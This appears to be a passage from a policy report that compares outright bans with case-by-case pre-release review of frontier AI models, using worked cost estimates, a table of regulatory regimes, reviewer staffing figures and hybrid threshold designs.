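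Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, as a real example of limited testing. The example is imperfect because the organisations were defending their own software. They could reveal a lot about the model's capabilities but very little about how criminals would use it.

The same approach could help with open weights. Suppose a developer must offer a model as a hosted service for six months before publishing the weights. If a dangerous model does a tenth of its total harm in that time, and officials spot half of such models before the six months are up, the share of harm left is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. Reviewers would then need to catch only 44% of dangerous models instead of 69%. If officials spotted just 5% of them, reviewers would still need to catch about 68%. Staged release is therefore useful for dangers that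 show up quickly in ordinary use.

In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) recommend addressing widespread, hard-to-reverse harms by testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. For frequent, fast-spreading harms, they prioritize a quick response. The worked example supports this division because testing beforehand matters most when H and m are high.

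### What the formula leaves out

**Correlated errors.** The formula gives the average number of misses, but not how they are distributed. If reviewers catch 80% of dangerous models and their mistakes are independent, the chance of missing five or more out of ten is about 3%, and missing all ten is almost impossible. But suppose they use the same test on every model, and there is a 20% chance that the test can't detect a new kind of danger. They still miss two models on average, but now there is a 20% chance that they miss all ten. A country that could cope with two disasters might not cope with ten. A ban avoids this problem, and a regulator can reduce it by using several teams with different methods.

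**Lobbying and favouritism.** The formula assumes that officials are honest and make only random mistakes. Companies lobby over a general rule once, usually in public and with their rivals watching. Individual approval gives them a reason to lobby over every product, and a friendly official can help one company without helping the others. Reviewers may then catch fewer of the dangerous models from well-connected companies and refuse more safe ones from everyone else. The swings in bank approvals show how much discretion officials have when criteria are vague. The secrecy of the 2026 US review makes any favouritism towards AI companies hard to detect.

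Developers can game a simple threshold, and they can also game case-by-case review as they learn what the tests measure. A review that catches 80% of dangerous models in its first year may catch a far smaller share by its third, even if the examiners are just as skilled. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends protecting test criteria from gaming and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. Of the four levels of assurance it describes, only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and that level is not yet feasible.

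Suppose a model is useful for a year before a better one replaces it. With a one-month review, the public loses a twelfth of the benefit of each safe model that eventually passes. For 72 such models the loss is 300 units, which is tolerable. Unless the delay also prevented some harm, a six-month review would lose 1,800 units and raise the total for a team that catches 80% from 3,400 to 5,200, which is more than the total for the ban. A long review is easier to accept for a cancer drug that will still be useful in ten years than for an AI model, which would often be obsolete by the time it was approved.

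The example assumes that a ban works perfectly and costs nothing to enforce. But a developer facing a ban has more reason to move abroad or train in secret than one facing a review it expects to pass. If the ban led to the release of one dangerous model that a review would have stopped, the ban would cost 5,500, and reviewers would need to catch only 59% of dangerous models to do better.

Most of these omissions make review look better than it is. Evasion is the main exception. A government choosing between the two approaches should therefore want reviewers to exceed the break-even figure by a comfortable margin, particularly if it has no independent evidence of how many dangerous models they catch.

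### The cases side by side

The regimes in earlier sections differ in how well anyone could fill in these numbers.

| Regime | Measure used | Who decides | Conditions | Outcome data | Speed | Can officials reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US truck drivers' exemptions | Medical cutoffs and driving record | Federal agency | Medical reports, record checks, two-year expiry | Crashes compared with control drivers, without mileage | Six months to almost a year | Yes, by revoking the exemption |
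| Cancer drugs with accelerated approval | Tumour shrinkage or another early sign | FDA | Confirmatory trial | Trial results, often late | Median of about seven months | Yes, but withdrawal has taken years |
| AI eye test | Disease detected and healthy patients cleared | FDA | Staff training, control of software changes | Mostly makers' incident reports | Goal of 150 days | Yes, by recall |
| California driverless cars | Test miles and a safety case | State agencies | Limits on roads, speed and weather, crash reports | Crashes and mileage | Six weeks to eight months for passenger permits | Yes, within days |
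| EU duties for the largest models | Training compute | Developer reports, Commission can add or remove models | Testing, security, incident reports | Incident reports to the Commission | No wait for approval | Only while the model is hosted |
| US review of AI models in 2026 | Classified hacking tests | Federal officials | Early access, approved users | None published | About two to three weeks for the June restrictions | Only while the model is hosted |
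| AI companies' frameworks | Capability tests | The company | Stronger safeguards, internal monitoring | Company reports | 27 days for OpenAI's Astra | Only while the model is hosted |

Driverless cars have the most complete data for the formula. California has data on how far the cars drive and how often they crash, and can compare them with human drivers. But the rate of false refusals is unknown for driverless cars, as it is for truck drivers and medicines.

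Decisions under the AI regimes are quick, but there is little data on their outcomes, partly because the regimes are new and partly because the harms they are mainly meant to prevent are rare. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm from AI after release, since even a well-designed safety policy will not prevent every serious incident. Such reports would improve estimates of m and of the smaller harms but would reveal little about the largest.

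### How many reviewers would be needed

A rough estimate of the workload depends on the number of reviews, the length of each, and the number of people working on it. The US framework allows up to 30 days, or about 21 working days, and OpenAI spent 27 days on Astra. This estimate assumes ten full-time evaluators for each model, each working 220 days a year. A 21-day review then takes 210 working days of staff time, or nearly one person's full year.

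The forecasts described in the section on AI law imply that about 15 new models a year will come from training runs close in size to the largest, and that between 20 and 80 a year will exceed the EU threshold.

| Models reviewed | Reviews a year | Reviews under way at once | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those close to the largest training run | 15 | 1 | 14 |
| All above 10²⁵ FLOP, low forecast | 20 | 2 | 19 |
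| All above 10²⁵ FLOP, high forecast | 80 | 7 | 76 |
| High forecast, with three major updates to each model | 320 | 26 | 305 |

The errors and administrative costs of case-by-case approval depend largely on how many updates the regulator reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A regulator that reviews only new models could manage with a small office, but many of its approvals would soon be out of date. Reviewing every major update would require hundreds of specialists, whom AI companies also want to hire.

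These figures are for a fairly quick review. METR's study of research at Anthropic took months, and 90-day reviews would require three times as many staff. Automated tests would reduce that number, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends automating checks wherever possible. At an assumed $300,000 a year for each evaluator, a 30-day review would cost about $290,000 in staff time, between the FDA's fees for a new type of moderate-risk device and for a high-risk one. Computing power and secure facilities would add to the cost. A leading developer could easily afford this, but a university might not be able to.

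If the law limits reviews to 30 days and the agency has half the staff it needs, officials will probably meet the deadline by testing less, and catch fewer dangerous models. The shortage would then cause neither a backlog nor a drop in the number of reviews completed on time. Many governments would struggle to run any review at all. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents and near misses.

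### Designs that mix the two approaches

A government can use a threshold to decide which models to review. This saves money if the threshold picks out a riskier group, because review is wasteful when very few of the models are dangerous. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous and the other numbers are unchanged. Releasing every model would cost 1,000 units. Reviewing every model would cost 1,490, even if the reviewers caught the dangerous one, because they would also refuse about 20 safe ones.

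If reviewers catch 80% of dangerous models and there is no useful monitoring, review breaks even when about 1.9% of the models in a group are dangerous. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the break-even share falls to about 0.2%. A regulator worried about mass-casualty attacks should therefore set the threshold much lower than one worried about fraud, and accept that most reviews will find nothing. It also needs the power, which the European Commission has, to call in a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

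A rebuttable presumption bars every model above the threshold unless its developer proves that it is safe. Some developers will not apply. Suppose that the developers of half the safe models and half the dangerous ones do, and reviewers catch 80% of the dangerous models they review. The public loses 45 safe models whose developers never apply (2,250 units) and nine that reviewers wrongly refuse (450). One dangerous model gets through (1,000), and the 50 reviews add 250. The total is 3,950, compared with 3,400 for reviewing everything and 4,500 for the ban.

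If the harm is 10,000, the same presumption costs 12,950, reviewing everything costs 21,400, and the ban still costs 4,500. A presumption is a compromise that limits the damage from poor reviewers. It works better if developers of dangerous models know that their models are dangerous and don't apply. The optimism that Guerreiro and colleagues describe would weaken this effect, because a developer who believes that a dangerous model is safe will still apply.

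A threshold can also be a condition of approval. A regulator might approve a model once and let its developer release updates without a new review as long as the model stays below a set score on a hacking test. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a similar rule for audits, whose findings would lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A threshold condition would remove many of the 320 reviews in the workload table. It would also make oversight depend heavily on one test, so the regulator should keep part of the test secret and change it regularly.

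As evidence accumulates, a regulator can turn individual approvals into a general rule, as the FDA did for AI eye tests and trucking regulators did for drivers' eyesight. The worked example roughly suggests that reviewing a class of AI models is no longer worth its cost once fewer than about 1.9% of them are dangerous. To show this with 95% confidence, a regulator would need about 160 similar models in a row with none turning out to be dangerous. That would take almost 11 years at 15 models a year, or two years at 80. If the harm is 10,000, the regulator would need about 1,600 models.

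This calculation assumes that a model's danger would become apparent, which is reasonable for fraud but doubtful for a rare catastrophe. It also requires models similar enough to count as one class, and few designs last 11 years. A regulator could make faster progress with narrow exemptions, such as one for models that are no more capable than a model already on public sale and have safeguards at least as strong. Such a model adds little danger, so the regulator needs evidence only that the two are comparable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra might have qualified. The government held it back in June, although the company rated it about level with a model already on sale. The exemption should expire after a year or two, because comparisons with last year's models become unreliable as people find new ways to use them.
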